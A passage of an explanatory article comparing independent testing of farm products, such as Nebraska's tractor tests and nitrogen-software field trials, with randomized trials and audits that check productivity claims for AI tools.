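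In each office, the tool week comes first in two of the four blocks and second in the other two, and the office draws one of the six possible orders at random. If staff are steadily getting faster for some other reason, that trend cancels out. Each office draws separately, so a sudden flood of complaints is likely to reach some offices in a week with the tool and others in a week without it.

The outcome is the number of requests resolved per person per day. A request counts as resolved only if the customer doesn't come back about it within seven days, so quick but useless replies don't raise the total. Reviewers also grade a sample of replies without knowing which weeks they came from.

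The firm keeps a version record of the model and its release date, the effort setting, the standing instructions, and the documents and software the assistant can use. Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be hard to work out afterwards exactly what input an AI agent received, because the instructions come from several places, including the model's provider.

In each block, the firm subtracts the control week's result from the tool week's, then averages the four differences for each office. It treats the twelve office averages as twelve observations. Treating every request as a separate observation would make the result look far more certain than it is, as would happen with thousands of yield readings from a field split in half.

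Before the trial starts, the firm should also set a rule for deciding whether the claim holds. No trial could confirm a gain of exactly 6, so the firm and the developer agree that 4.5, three-quarters of the claim, would be close enough. The claim holds if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 4.5 and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes 4.5, the trial is inconclusive.

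Suppose the office averages are 5, 2, 4, 1, 6, 3, −1, 4, 2, 5, 3 and 2 extra requests a day. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1.95, so the standard error is 1.95/√12 = 0.56. With twelve offices, the interval extends 2.2 standard errors on either side of the mean, from 1.8 to 4.2. The claim fails, and the gap is 3 requests a day.

The firm may still want the tool. If it costs $9 per person per day and each extra request saves $6 of staff time, the break-even gain is 1.5 requests per person per day, which is below the whole interval. A thirteenth office could get a very different result, though, because the prediction interval for the same trial there runs from −1.5 to 7.5 requests.

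### Habits, sharing and updates

Staff who use the assistant for a week may learn phrases and shortcuts that they keep using in the control week. If the tool adds 6 requests and staff keep a third of that gain without it, the trial measures a gain of only 4. The firm can leave out data from the first two days of each week to let habits fade, which trialists call a *washout*. This makes the estimate less precise. If half the variance between the office averages comes from real differences between offices and half from week-to-week noise, using three days of data a week instead of five widens the confidence interval by about 15%.

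A washout doesn't help if people have learned something lasting from the tool. That learning is a real benefit, but it also raises output in the periods without the tool, so switching the tool on and off underestimates its effect. The firm could instead give the assistant to six offices for the whole trial and withhold it from the other six. This compares different offices, so if their usual output varies with a standard deviation of 5 requests, the interval grows from about ±1.2 to ±6.4, which is too wide to check a claim of 6. If the firm also measures every office's output beforehand, and that output has a correlation of 0.9 with later output, adjusting for it narrows the interval to about ±2.8.

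Sharing has a similar effect to spray drifting onto an untreated strip. If half the staff in an office have the assistant, they may pass its drafts to the other half, and the measured gain shrinks. Switching whole offices prevents this, but people in one office tend to perform alike, so each person adds less information. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of people by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

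Here *m* is the number of people in each office and *ρ* is the correlation between colleagues' results. With twelve offices of 20 people and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so 240 people provide about as much information as 83 independent ones. Less information is lost when each office serves as its own control, because whatever its staff always have in common cancels out.

The developer may also update the assistant halfway through the trial. The simplest remedy is to keep the same version throughout, which doesn't reduce precision, but the result may then apply to a version the developer no longer sells. If the firm can't keep the same version, it should ask the developer to release updates between blocks and report the results for each version separately. With two blocks for each version, each interval is about 22% wider than the original. The new version would have to add about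 1.8 requests more than the old one for the difference to be significant.

### METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that used tasks in place of strips. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

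The developers listed the tasks before the coin toss, so they couldn't appear more productive by splitting one job into several. They logged how long each task took, including time spent on any changes that reviewers asked for. They also recorded their screens, and the researchers found only three breaches of the AI ban in 54 recordings.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before the trial, the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

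The raw averages differed by more, 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Adjusting for the forecasts reduced the effect of this imbalance, much as blocks reduce the effect of uneven soil in a field trial.

The recordings suggest that developers using AI lost time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them, even though they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, and Becker and colleagues thought that AI might substantially speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

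The 19% figure is now out of date, because far more capable models have replaced those in the trial. But the 39-point difference between what developers believed and what the researchers measured is still a good reason not to rely on a staff survey.

### When people won't work without the tool

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, compare the results:

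| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates very weak evidence of how large the speed-up is. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

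Among the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had left out tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that the draw assigned to be done without AI.

A trial can miss most of the gain from AI if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven and 60% on the other three. If she withholds those three, the trial measures a saving of 5%, although the average over all ten is 21.5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) supports this concern. It reanalysed METR's data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

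The recorded times were also unreliable for some developers, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates and that the study needed a new design. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more developers to agree to do some tasks without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part, and the trial would be less precise.

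An employer can draw the sample from its whole staff and all their work, which removes much of this selection. But it can't easily stop staff from using chatbots on their own phones. Suppose they use AI on 90% of requests in tool weeks and 20% in control weeks. The difference in use is 70 percentage points, so a gain of 6 per day with full use shows up as 4.2. To detect this smaller gain with the same power, the firm needs about twice as much data (1/0.7² = 2.04).

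The firm should compare the weeks as the draw assigned them, an approach called *intention-to-treat* analysis. It shouldn't move the rule-breakers' results into the tool group, because people who insist on using the tool may differ from their colleagues. It can then divide 4.2 by 0.7 to estimate the gain from actual use, but the interval widens in the same proportion.

### Trials that found gains

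In METR's next design, used in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had AI. METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that further trains an AI model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so it was about 1.8 times as fast.

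Nobody had to work without AI, and nobody could withhold a favourite task, so the design avoids both problems from the previous trial. But it measures the gain over an older model, which is more useful to an office deciding whether to upgrade than to one that has no AI yet. The pilot also used only one task, so it resembles a trial in a single field, however many people took part.

A set task can also favour the tool. Becker and colleagues cite earlier experiments on set programming tasks that found speed-ups of 56% and 21%. The 56% speed-up was for building a very basic web server, which probably resembled many examples in the model's training data.

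The two 2026 medical trials described earlier also found gains, but they randomised different units as their strips. The Chinese hospitals randomised patients, and consultations were 29% shorter for those who used the chatbot alone. Penda Health's later trial randomised clinicians. Their notes improved but treatment failures didn't fall significantly, so whether the tool produced a gain depends on which outcome is used to judge it.

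### The 2026 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. The guidelines draw on practice in medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Many match what a careful agronomist does, such as publishing the plan and the main outcome to be measured before the trial, and recording any departures from the plan. Researchers should measure participants' skill and experience with AI before assigning them to groups, log how much they use the tool, and look for harms such as loss of skill.

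Some of the advice applies to research more than to purchasing. One guideline recommends giving the control group the same software with the AI features switched off, to separate the effect of the AI from that of a better interface. A buyer pays for the AI and the interface together, so its control group should use the software staff use now.

The guidelines also recommend that new claims about AI rest on results that chance alone would produce less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. Under this stricter standard, a trial needs about 70% more data to keep 80% power. In the twelve-office example, the gain of 3 requests easily meets the standard, but its 99.5% interval runs from 1.0 to 5.0, which includes both the break-even gain of 1.5 and the agreed threshold of 4.5. A firm that can cancel its subscription next month has less reason to insist on this standard than a government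 deciding on policy.

Finding out whether the tool helps new staff more than experienced staff takes about four times as much data as measuring its average effect. A firm with twelve offices should therefore treat any difference it sees between the two groups as an idea to test in another trial.

Using the paper's template for wording a result, the finding for the support assistant would read roughly: among support staff in twelve offices, having the assistant caused an estimated gain of 3 resolved requests per person per day (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 4.2), compared with working without it, over eight weeks. A claim about other kinds of work or a later version of the assistant would need more evidence. The paper states that nobody has yet tested whether trials that follow the guidelines give better answers.

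### Nitrogen software tested against the crop

Farm researchers have already tested decision software in fields. Maize growers have to choose a nitrogen rate without knowing how much the soil will supply or the rain will wash away. Tools that recommend how much to apply range from simple formulas to programs that simulate the soil and the crop.

Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues (2020), in *Corn nitrogen rate recommendation tools’ performance*, compared the nitrogen rates recommended by 31 tools with the most profitable rates at 49 sites in eight Midwestern states. (They counted a tool twice if it gave advice for two application times.) To find the most profitable rate at each site, they grew maize at eight nitrogen rates, from none to 315 kilograms a hectare, and measured the yields. This gave them a right answer for every site, as a benchmark would, but one based on real crops.

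Only 10 of the 31 tools tended to recommend more nitrogen where the crop needed more, and the best of them explained just 20% of the variation in need. Farmers' usual rates were within 30 kilograms of the most profitable rate at about 30% of sites, compared with 44% for the best tools. Maize-N, a program that simulates crop growth using weather data, was that close at 18% of sites when nitrogen was applied at planting and 14% when most of it was applied later. A grower who replaced her own judgement with Maize-N would have been further from the most profitable rate on average.

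Most tools still gave similar profits, with Maize-N the exception. Near the most profitable rate, a little more fertilizer costs about as much as the extra grain is worth, so small errors barely reduce profit, though doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. A tool can therefore be noticeably more accurate than the others but earn the farmer almost nothing extra.

Adapt-N, a program developed at Cornell University and sold by Ever.Ag, raised profit by an average of $30 an acre, according to *Optimizing nitrogen management in corn production by location, management, and weather* (van Es and Marjerison, 2026). Marjerison works for Ever.Ag. The figure comes from Sela et al. (2016), who compared Adapt-N with growers' own nitrogen rates in 113 strip trials in Iowa and New York.

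The article also states that yield held steady or rose in 83% of the fields where Adapt-N recommended less nitrogen. But in the caption to its yield graph, 83% is instead the share of trials in which Adapt-N recommended less nitrogen.

Later trials in Nebraska found no such profit. Norquest (2023), in *Evaluation of Dynamic Model Based Nitrogen Management Tools for Corn*, tested Adapt-N and a rival program, Granular, at 15 farm sites. The trials compared each program with growers' usual management in randomised, field-length strips, and used small areas with several nitrogen rates to measure how much nitrogen each field had needed. Adapt-N's typical error in estimating that need was a quarter smaller than the growers', while Granular's was slightly larger than the growers'. Neither program significantly changed yield or profit, although Adapt-N used nitrogen more efficiently.

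Paccioretti, Balboa and colleagues (2025), in *On‐farm testing of a dynamic model‐based corn nitrogen management tool*, likewise found that Adapt-N and growers performed about equally across nine Nebraska sites. The shortfall from the claimed $30 could be most of that amount, but a non-significant difference doesn't mean that the gain was zero. The control may explain part of the shortfall, because the growers were experienced, worked with researchers, and already applied nitrogen at close to the best rates. A grower who routinely applies too much would gain more from Adapt-N.

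Results on single fields vary widely. On one Nebraska field in 2020, Granular recommended an average of 89 pounds of nitrogen an acre and Adapt-N recommended 34, according to the University of Nebraska-Lincoln. On another farm, the grower's usual management earned $32 an acre more than Granular's advice, with very similar yields. Ever.Ag repeats the $30 figure on its product page but tells customers to "validate locally".

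Paccioretti, Puntel and colleagues (2025) found that adjusting nitrogen with crop sensors outperformed growers' practice in maize fields with moderate to high variability. On a uniform field, one rate suits most of the crop, so adjusting it helps little.

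## Who tests farm products independently, and who pays

Nebraska growers had something to compare with Adapt-N's advertised $30 an acre because researchers had chosen to test it, found the money and published a result that the seller might not like. Four American arrangements divide up this work in different ways:

| | Who chooses the products | Who pays | Who publishes | If a claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
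| Nebraska tractor tests | State law, which covers every model above a certain size | Manufacturers, through test fees | The state university | The state can refuse a sales permit |
| NCERA-103, a committee of public researchers | The researchers | Universities, plus any grants the members find | The committee and its members' universities | The product stays on sale |
| University variety trials | Seed companies | Mostly seed companies, through entry fees | The university | The variety ranks low in the results |
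| Iowa Soybean Association trials | The association's staff | Soybean farmers, while companies supply samples | The association | Farmers can decide not to buy |

### Crozier's tractors and the Nebraska law

In 1916 Wilmot Crozier, who farmed near Osceola, Nebraska, bought a Ford tractor that had no connection to Henry Ford. The manufacturer had hired a man called Ford so that it could use his name, according to History Nebraska's *Wilmot F. Crozier and Tractor Testing in Nebraska*. Farm Collector's *Nebraska tractor tests held manufacturers to their claims* reports that the tractor cost $350, when most cost more than $1,000, and was rated for two ploughs. It barely ran and couldn't pull two ploughs. Crozier got a replacement and then tried a used tractor of another make, but neither was any better. He finally bought a Rumely OilPull rated for three ploughs, and it pulled five.

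Crozier, who won a seat in the state legislature, began to wonder if there was "some way to induce all tractor companies to tell the truth". Existing tractor competitions were little help to buyers. *The Nebraska Tractor Test Law, 1919-1927* (Gas Engine Magazine, 1970) explains that their methods varied too much for the results to be conclusive, and that the organisers gave the results to manufacturers for confidential use. In April 1919 a division of the manufacturers' own trade association voted to ask the US Department of Agriculture to run official tests. The agriculture committee in Congress refused because it didn't consider this a proper job for a federal agency.

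Nebraska acted alone, with a law that took effect on 15 July 1919. Nobody could sell a tractor model in the state without a permit. To get one, the manufacturer had to submit the model to the University of Nebraska, where a board of three engineers compared its performance with the published claims. If the test didn't support the claims, the state could not issue the permit. Manufacturers could sell under a temporary permit while waiting for a test. They also had to keep spare parts in the state.

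In *The Nebraska tractor law and rules for official tractor tests* (1919), Chase, Brackett and colleagues wrote that the law was meant to encourage better tractors and help farmers use them successfully. They were the first board and its chief tester, and they expected the public results to be useful to farmers, dealers and manufacturers' engineers.

Manufacturers were hostile at first. When a group of them met in Lincoln in June 1919, a few wanted to fight the law in court, but the others decided against it after board members explained their plans. According to Gas Engine Magazine, the manufacturers worried most that other states would pass similar laws.

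### How the engineers tested a tractor

The board first planned to test the tractors by having them plough, but dropped this plan because it might have had to plough up the campus. Instead, each tractor pulled a heavy test car around a half-mile cinder track, which measured its *drawbar* power, the power available for pulling. Farmers also used tractors to drive machines such as threshers with a belt, so the engineers measured belt power with a dynamometer, which puts a load on an engine and records its output.

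The tests followed a fixed order:

1. The tractor worked for 12 hours at between one-third of its full load and full load, to loosen it up. The manufacturer's representative could adjust it during this run.
2. It drove the dynamometer for two hours at its rated load. The engineers then varied the load without readjusting the engine, to measure fuel use and see how steadily it held its speed.
3. It ran for an hour at maximum belt load.
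4. It pulled its rated load around the track for ten hours.
5. It made a series of short, increasingly heavy pulls until its wheels slipped too much.

Afterwards, the engineers took parts of the tractor apart to look for wear and to check that it matched the manufacturer's specifications.

The first tractor to finish, on 9 April 1920, was a Waterloo Boy "12-25". The name meant 12 horsepower at the drawbar and 25 at the belt, and its measured maximums were 15.98 and just over 25. Some margin at the drawbar was expected, since a rating is a load the tractor should be able to pull for hours. The engineers also found that the governor, which controls the engine's speed, worked erratically, but they didn't disqualify the tractor.

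By 27 October 1920 the board had completed 65 tests. Another three tractors dropped out after preliminary tests, and manufacturers withdrew 35 applications before sending a tractor. Together these account for the 103 applications that *Nebraska Tractor Tests* (Sjogren, 1921) reports for the season. Sjogren, a member of the board, also reported that 39 of the 68 tractors that arrived went through without changes and 29 needed some. Only 38% of the applications therefore led to a tractor that went through the tests as delivered.

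Some of the 35 withdrawals probably came from manufacturers who expected to fail the test. But tractor sales were also falling sharply as farm prices crashed, so other manufacturers may have been unable to afford the test or may have been going out of business.

Gas Engine Magazine describes several ways manufacturers had inflated their tractors' ratings. Some gave the power of the bare engine, corrected to standard conditions, instead of the power that reached the drawbar or belt. Others calculated the maximum pull from the engine's peak power as if the wheels never slipped, though wheels do slip in a field. Some didn't know how powerful their tractors were and relied on figures from the companies that made the parts.

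A tractor that passed the test could do what its manufacturer claimed, at least on a well-kept track with a skilled driver. The test didn't measure performance in the field, where a farmer with wet clay or a worn engine would get less pull from the same model.

### What happens when a claim is false

The law still requires the board to compare each test with the manufacturer's claims about power and fuel. If any claim is false, the board must recommend that the state refuse the permit, according to Justia's *2019 Nebraska Revised Statutes* (2019).

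The law also protects people who buy a tractor sold under a temporary permit before its test (Justia, *2020 Nebraska Revised Statutes*, 2020). If the tractor then doesn't meet its specifications, the manufacturer has to notify every Nebraska buyer and either bring the tractors up to standard or remedy any harm to the buyers. It can't avoid this by rewriting its advertisements. A manufacturer that doesn't deliver the tractor for testing on the agreed date has to buy back the ones it sold and can't get another temporary permit for five years.

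The test tractor must be a stock model, with no accessories that ordinary buyers don't get. In the 1930s the manufacturers certified this, according to Nebraska Tractor Test Laboratory's *Nebraska Tractor Tests* (1938), so the board depended partly on their honesty. The board also read their advertising, and when a claim seemed excessive, it quoted the claim in the public test report, which cost five cents. The manufacturer then corrected the claim in new literature.

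Leonard Bashford, the laboratory's director from 1998 to 2006, said that measured horsepower was always at or above the advertised figure, according to The Western Producer's *Nebraska Tractor Test still pulling for farmer*. Manufacturers may have become more cautious in their claims as well as better at building tractors. Bashford also said that most manufacturers don't like to advertise drawbar power, the power available for pulling, because it depends so much on the surface. Farmers care about it, so the laboratory measures it for larger tractors, always on the same concrete.

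### Did the tests improve tractors?

Tractors improved quickly in the law's first years. The models tested in 1920 averaged 7.56 horsepower-hours per gallon of fuel, and those tested in 1927 averaged 9.80, or 30% more. Over the same period, their weight fell from 356 to 233 pounds per horsepower. The Nebraska Tractor Test Laboratory (2020) credits the law with eliminating disreputable manufacturers. It adds that models without a successful Nebraska test became harder to sell in other states too.

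These figures have no control, and other explanations are at least as plausible. White, in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, attributes much of the change to the market and doesn't mention the Nebraska tests. Hundreds of firms had entered the business by 1920. Many merged or closed in the farm depressions of 1920–21 and 1930–32, and by the early 1930s seven companies dominated the industry. Henry Ford cut the price of his Fordson tractor from $625 to $395 in 1922, and White argues that competition with Ford pushed International Harvester to make major improvements.

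If the weakest tractor firms were going to fail anyway, their failure would have raised the average performance of tractors on the market even if nobody had improved a design. To isolate the effect of Nebraska's 1919 tractor-testing law, a historian would have to compare models sold in the state with models that manufacturers kept out of it, before and after the law passed.

The direct effects are more modest but easier to document. Manufacturers changed 29 tractors during the first season of testing and later corrected advertisements that the board had questioned. The laboratory began measuring noise in 1971, after farmers asked for help choosing quieter tractors. The laboratory says manufacturers began competing to reduce noise as soon as the results appeared in its reports.

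### Why Nebraska accepted other stations' tests

The fee for a test was $500 in the early years, according to Farm Collector. Farm Show's *Nebraska Tractor Test Lab Struggling To Survive* reports that by 1987 it was about $10,000 plus the cost of shipping the tractor to and from Lincoln. Nebraskans bought only 1,325 tractors in 1986, 1.2% of the national total.

This made the state easy to avoid. Suppose a manufacturer sold 20 tractors of one model in Nebraska, and those were 1.2% of the model's national sales. The fee would come to $500 for each tractor sold in Nebraska, but only $6 for each one sold nationwide. Farmers in every state could use the published results, but a manufacturer could avoid the fee by not selling in Nebraska, and some did.

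Many manufacturers were also paying for two tests. Tractors sold overseas had to meet the test codes of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries. In a debate in the Nebraska Legislature (1986), Senator Rod Johnson said he thought more than three-quarters of the tractors tested in Nebraska had already had an OECD test. The legislature was considering a bill to accept either test and turn the Nebraska laboratory into an OECD station. Senators heard that if the bill failed, manufacturers would try to set up an OECD station in another state.

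The bill passed. The technical standard probably changed little, since the Nebraska laboratory describes the OECD performance test as essentially the same as its own. But manufacturers could now choose who tested their tractors, and other governments subsidised their testing stations generously. The Nebraska laboratory had been testing about 45 tractors a year. It tested 16 in 1986, and partway through 1987 it had tested none that year and had no bookings.

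According to Farm Show, the manufacturer Case-IH planned to test five models at its own factory in North Dakota, supervised by an OECD-approved engineer from a government-funded Canadian institute. Louis Leviticus, the laboratory's chief engineer, objected to manufacturers being responsible for testing their own products. "What good is performance testing if it has no credibility?" he asked. The Canadian engineer would have provided some independence, but Case-IH would still have chosen him and provided the test site.

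In May 1987 the Nebraska Legislature debated another bill under which Nebraska's engineers would review results from other stations (Nebraska Legislature, 1987). The OECD provides only the testing procedures, so the board still has a role when another station does the test. Nebraska's engineers compare the results with the manufacturer's claims.

The laboratory survived, partly by taking other work. In Nebraska Newspapers (1996), Leviticus said the laboratory did any engineering work it could get money for and had once tested a Sno-Cat built for drilling polar ice. Up to 30 part-time students now provide much of the labour each semester. By 2007 the laboratory had tested more than 1,900 models and was the only OECD testing site in the country, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Tractor testing to continue*.

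The law now covers fewer tractors. In 1986 it applied to models of 20 horsepower or more, but by 2020 only those of 100 horsepower or more needed a permit. Farmers can't claim a sales-tax exemption on a model without a permit, which encourages manufacturers of smaller tractors to apply for one too.

### Public researchers who pick the products

Soil additives and unusual fertilizers are harder to keep up with than tractors because so many new ones appear. In and around the Midwest, members of a committee called NCERA-103 share the work of testing them. They come from *land-grant universities* (the state universities that run experiment stations and extension services) in about a dozen states, and they contributed most of the 61 microbe trials that Franzen and colleagues summarised.

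The researchers choose what to test, so a seller can't keep a product out of a trial by withdrawing an application. The committee's plan for 2022 to 2027, NIMSS's *Specialized Soil Amendments and Products, Growth Stimulants and Soil Fertility Management Programs*, also commits it to running a public website of independent results. NIMSS is the online system American universities use to manage joint farm research.

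In the plan's example, a farmer pays $10 an acre for an additive that supposedly lets her halve her phosphate fertilizer. The additive doesn't work, and she loses 20 bushels of maize an acre, worth $120. The committee puts her loss at $130 an acre, but she also saved $20 an acre on phosphate, so she is $110 an acre worse off than if she had used the full rate without the additive.

The committee posts a report when it has at least two site-years of data, meaning two sites in one year or one site in two years. This is a low bar compared with Utah State University Extension's recommendation of results from at least three growing conditions. With the variation assumed in the earlier twelve-farm example, two sites with four pairs of strips each would give a standard error of 4.1 bushels, so even an average gain of 8 bushels would be hard to distinguish from zero.

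A higher bar would leave farmers with no independent data on many more products. According to the committee, researchers could once test most of the unusual products on the market, but a "flood" of new ones has overwhelmed them. Many sellers do little or no field research and rely on a theory of why the product should work. The committee therefore also teaches farmers to run their own trials and urges them not to use a new product on a large area before testing it or reading independent results.

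NIMSS's *SAES-422 Multistate Research Activity Accomplishments Report* (2026) also describes limited funding for this kind of research and notes that nobody expects the committee to run large projects. The committee charged each state $120 to cover two years of website costs. The website had 702 active users, according to statistics from November 2025. By comparison, Pivot Bio reported 134 trials of a single product that year.

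If a product fails, the committee can publish the result but can't stop anyone from selling the product. The result may still affect sales indirectly, because the committee shares its findings with government agencies, including one that helps farmers pay for some nitrogen additives.

### Trials that seed companies enter

Many state universities run variety trials, in which seed companies typically pay a fee for each variety they enter. The fee doesn't depend on how well the variety performs. The university grows the varieties side by side and publishes their yields, so farmers see the poor results along with the good ones.

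However, the company decides which varieties to enter. In Germany, a new variety must go through official trials before anyone can sell it, but an American seed company can usually sell a variety that it has never entered in a university trial. A variety's absence from the tables could therefore mean that it is poor or too new, or that the company didn't want to pay.

Farmers can expect the variety that wins a trial to do less well the next year, because luck helps put a variety on top, just as it helps one AI model score higher than several others. Averages over several sites and years are a better guide because they have smaller errors.

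### Trials that farmers fund

Soybean farmers pay a levy, known as the checkoff, when they sell their crop, and it funds much of the Iowa Soybean Association's research. The association's On-Farm Network organises strip trials in members' fields. Companies supply samples of new products, and the network's staff test only those they think have scientific merit, according to Brown in *3 Reasons to Participate in a Strip Trial*. Each farmer gets a report on their own field and a summary of results from the other farms. The network keeps the detailed field data confidential unless the farmer agrees to release it.

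Farmers who pay for a trial benefit from a negative result as much as from a positive one. Doug Gronau, a farmer from Vail, Iowa, compared his combine's soybean head, the part that cuts the crop, with a newer type called a draper head. The network's staff measured how many beans each left in the field and found essentially no difference. Gronau was pleased to learn that his existing equipment worked well. A company selling draper heads would have had little reason to publish that result.

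Because the network relies on companies for samples, a seller could send a fresher or better batch than its dealers stock, which would matter especially for products that contain living microbes. The network could guard against this by buying the product from an ordinary dealer, much as Nebraska requires a stock tractor. The share of products that work is probably higher in the trials than among all products on sale, because the staff have already rejected the least promising ones.

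### How extension advisers use the results

A trial shows how a product performed where researchers tested it, and an extension adviser helps farmers work out whether it is likely to pay on their own land. In the Iowa fungicide trials described earlier, gains were larger after wet springs, so an adviser might recommend against buying the fungicide in a dry county but suggest trying it on a few strips in a wetter one. Advisers in both counties would also need to know the local crop price and how much disease the growers usually have.

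Advisers also help farmers judge the evidence. Utah State University Extension advises growers to treat a product's results with caution if they varied widely and nobody can explain why. It also recommends trying the product on one good field first and expanding only if it proves profitable.

This work depends on advisers knowing that the results exist. One NCERA-103 member emails extension staff a link to the committee's website every year, with an example of how to use it. Members also present results at field days and on podcasts. In its draft plan for 2027 to 2032, the committee calls itself an "information multiplier", because each member can pass on results from other states instead of testing every product in their own.

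Committee members often both test products and advise farmers, since they have research and extension duties. This helps them explain a trial's limits, but advising farmers leaves them less time to test the next product.

### The Maxicrop case

Publishing a bad result can also lead to a lawsuit. In New Zealand, the Bell-Booth Group sold a fertilizer called Maxicrop, and a television programme reported that officials at the Ministry of Agriculture and Fisheries thought it didn't work. Bell-Booth sued for defamation, and by December 1986 it was claiming $11.5 million from the government and the national broadcaster, according to Papers Past's *Maxicrop court hearing*. The judge refused the defendants' requests to make Bell-Booth guarantee money towards their legal bills in case it lost (known as security for costs).

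The defamation claim failed because the judge found that the officials' statements about the fertilizer were true. But the judge still held the government liable for negligence because it had breached a duty of care in making them (*Bell-Booth Group Ltd v Attorney-General*, 1989, lawreports.nz).

The Court of Appeal overturned the negligence finding in February 1989. It would not let a company use negligence law to win damages for reputational harm caused by true statements. Four years later, in a judgment reproduced in the Broadcasting Standards Authority's *TV3 v Eveready* (1993), the same court cited Maxicrop as a case in which broadcasting to a wide public had been appropriate.

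The government had the resources to keep going and eventually won, more than two years after the trial began. A university researcher or a small network of farmers might settle or stay silent when a company threatens to sue, even if their data is sound. Nebraska's engineers are in a stronger position because state law requires them to compare tractors with their advertised claims. It's hard to know how often legal threats keep other results from farmers, because unpublished results leave little trace.

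## Independent checks of AI claims, and what they could borrow from farming

Nebraska law requires engineers to check tractor makers' published claims. The American laws on AI auditing passed in 2026 don't require anyone to check a claim that a model completes 41% of business workflows. Many outsiders test AI models, but those with legal backing or access to unreleased models mostly look for dangers, such as whether a model could help someone build weapons.

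A *verifier* is an organisation, independent of the developer, that checks the developer's claims. Safety claims and performance claims need separate checks, because confirming that a model refuses to help with a cyberattack doesn't show whether it reads invoices correctly.

### Who tests AI systems in late 2026

Governments run some of the best-known testing institutes. The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models before release. The European Union appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*).

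Non-profit evaluators often work with the developers. Of the six most recent METR evaluations listed in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, five were partnerships with the developer, and the other covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR mainly measures how much AI agents can do on their own, but its trials with programmers measure how much AI helps people in ordinary jobs, which is unusual for such groups.

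Some evaluators now work inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes arrangements that give them the same kind of access as employees to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have since committed to giving outside evaluators access. But OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the purpose of outside evaluations as providing evidence about critical capabilities and safety measures. That leaves out most of what an accounts office wants to know.

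Organizations that run benchmarks, such as Artificial Analysis, Arena and Epoch AI, come closest to checking performance claims. They test models that customers can use and publish the scores, and Epoch's test of o3 showed how useful a second result can be. But they choose their own benchmarks and don't have to test what a developer has advertised. Their scores also measure a model's level of performance, so a buyer still can't tell from them how much gain to expect.

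### The new laws

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year.

The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties concerning *catastrophic risk*. The act defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The same part of the act forbids materially false statements about such risks. That rule doesn't cover exaggerated claims about ordinary performance, such as how well a model handles invoices.

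Illinois lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish the report within 30 days but may first remove trade secrets and security details. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

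Two California laws signed on 9 September 2026 set standards for verifiers but don't require anyone to hire one. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending organizations that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest.

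A company might voluntarily hire a designated verifier because a court can consider the audit if someone sues the company over harm from its AI. The word "risks" could cover inaccurate output in some uses, such as medicine, so a verifier might examine accuracy there. But the law doesn't require a check of advertised performance.

The second law, listed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a state register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that it includes standards for their independence and transparency. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the outlet that she saw the two laws as a first step towards a system that requires more audits.

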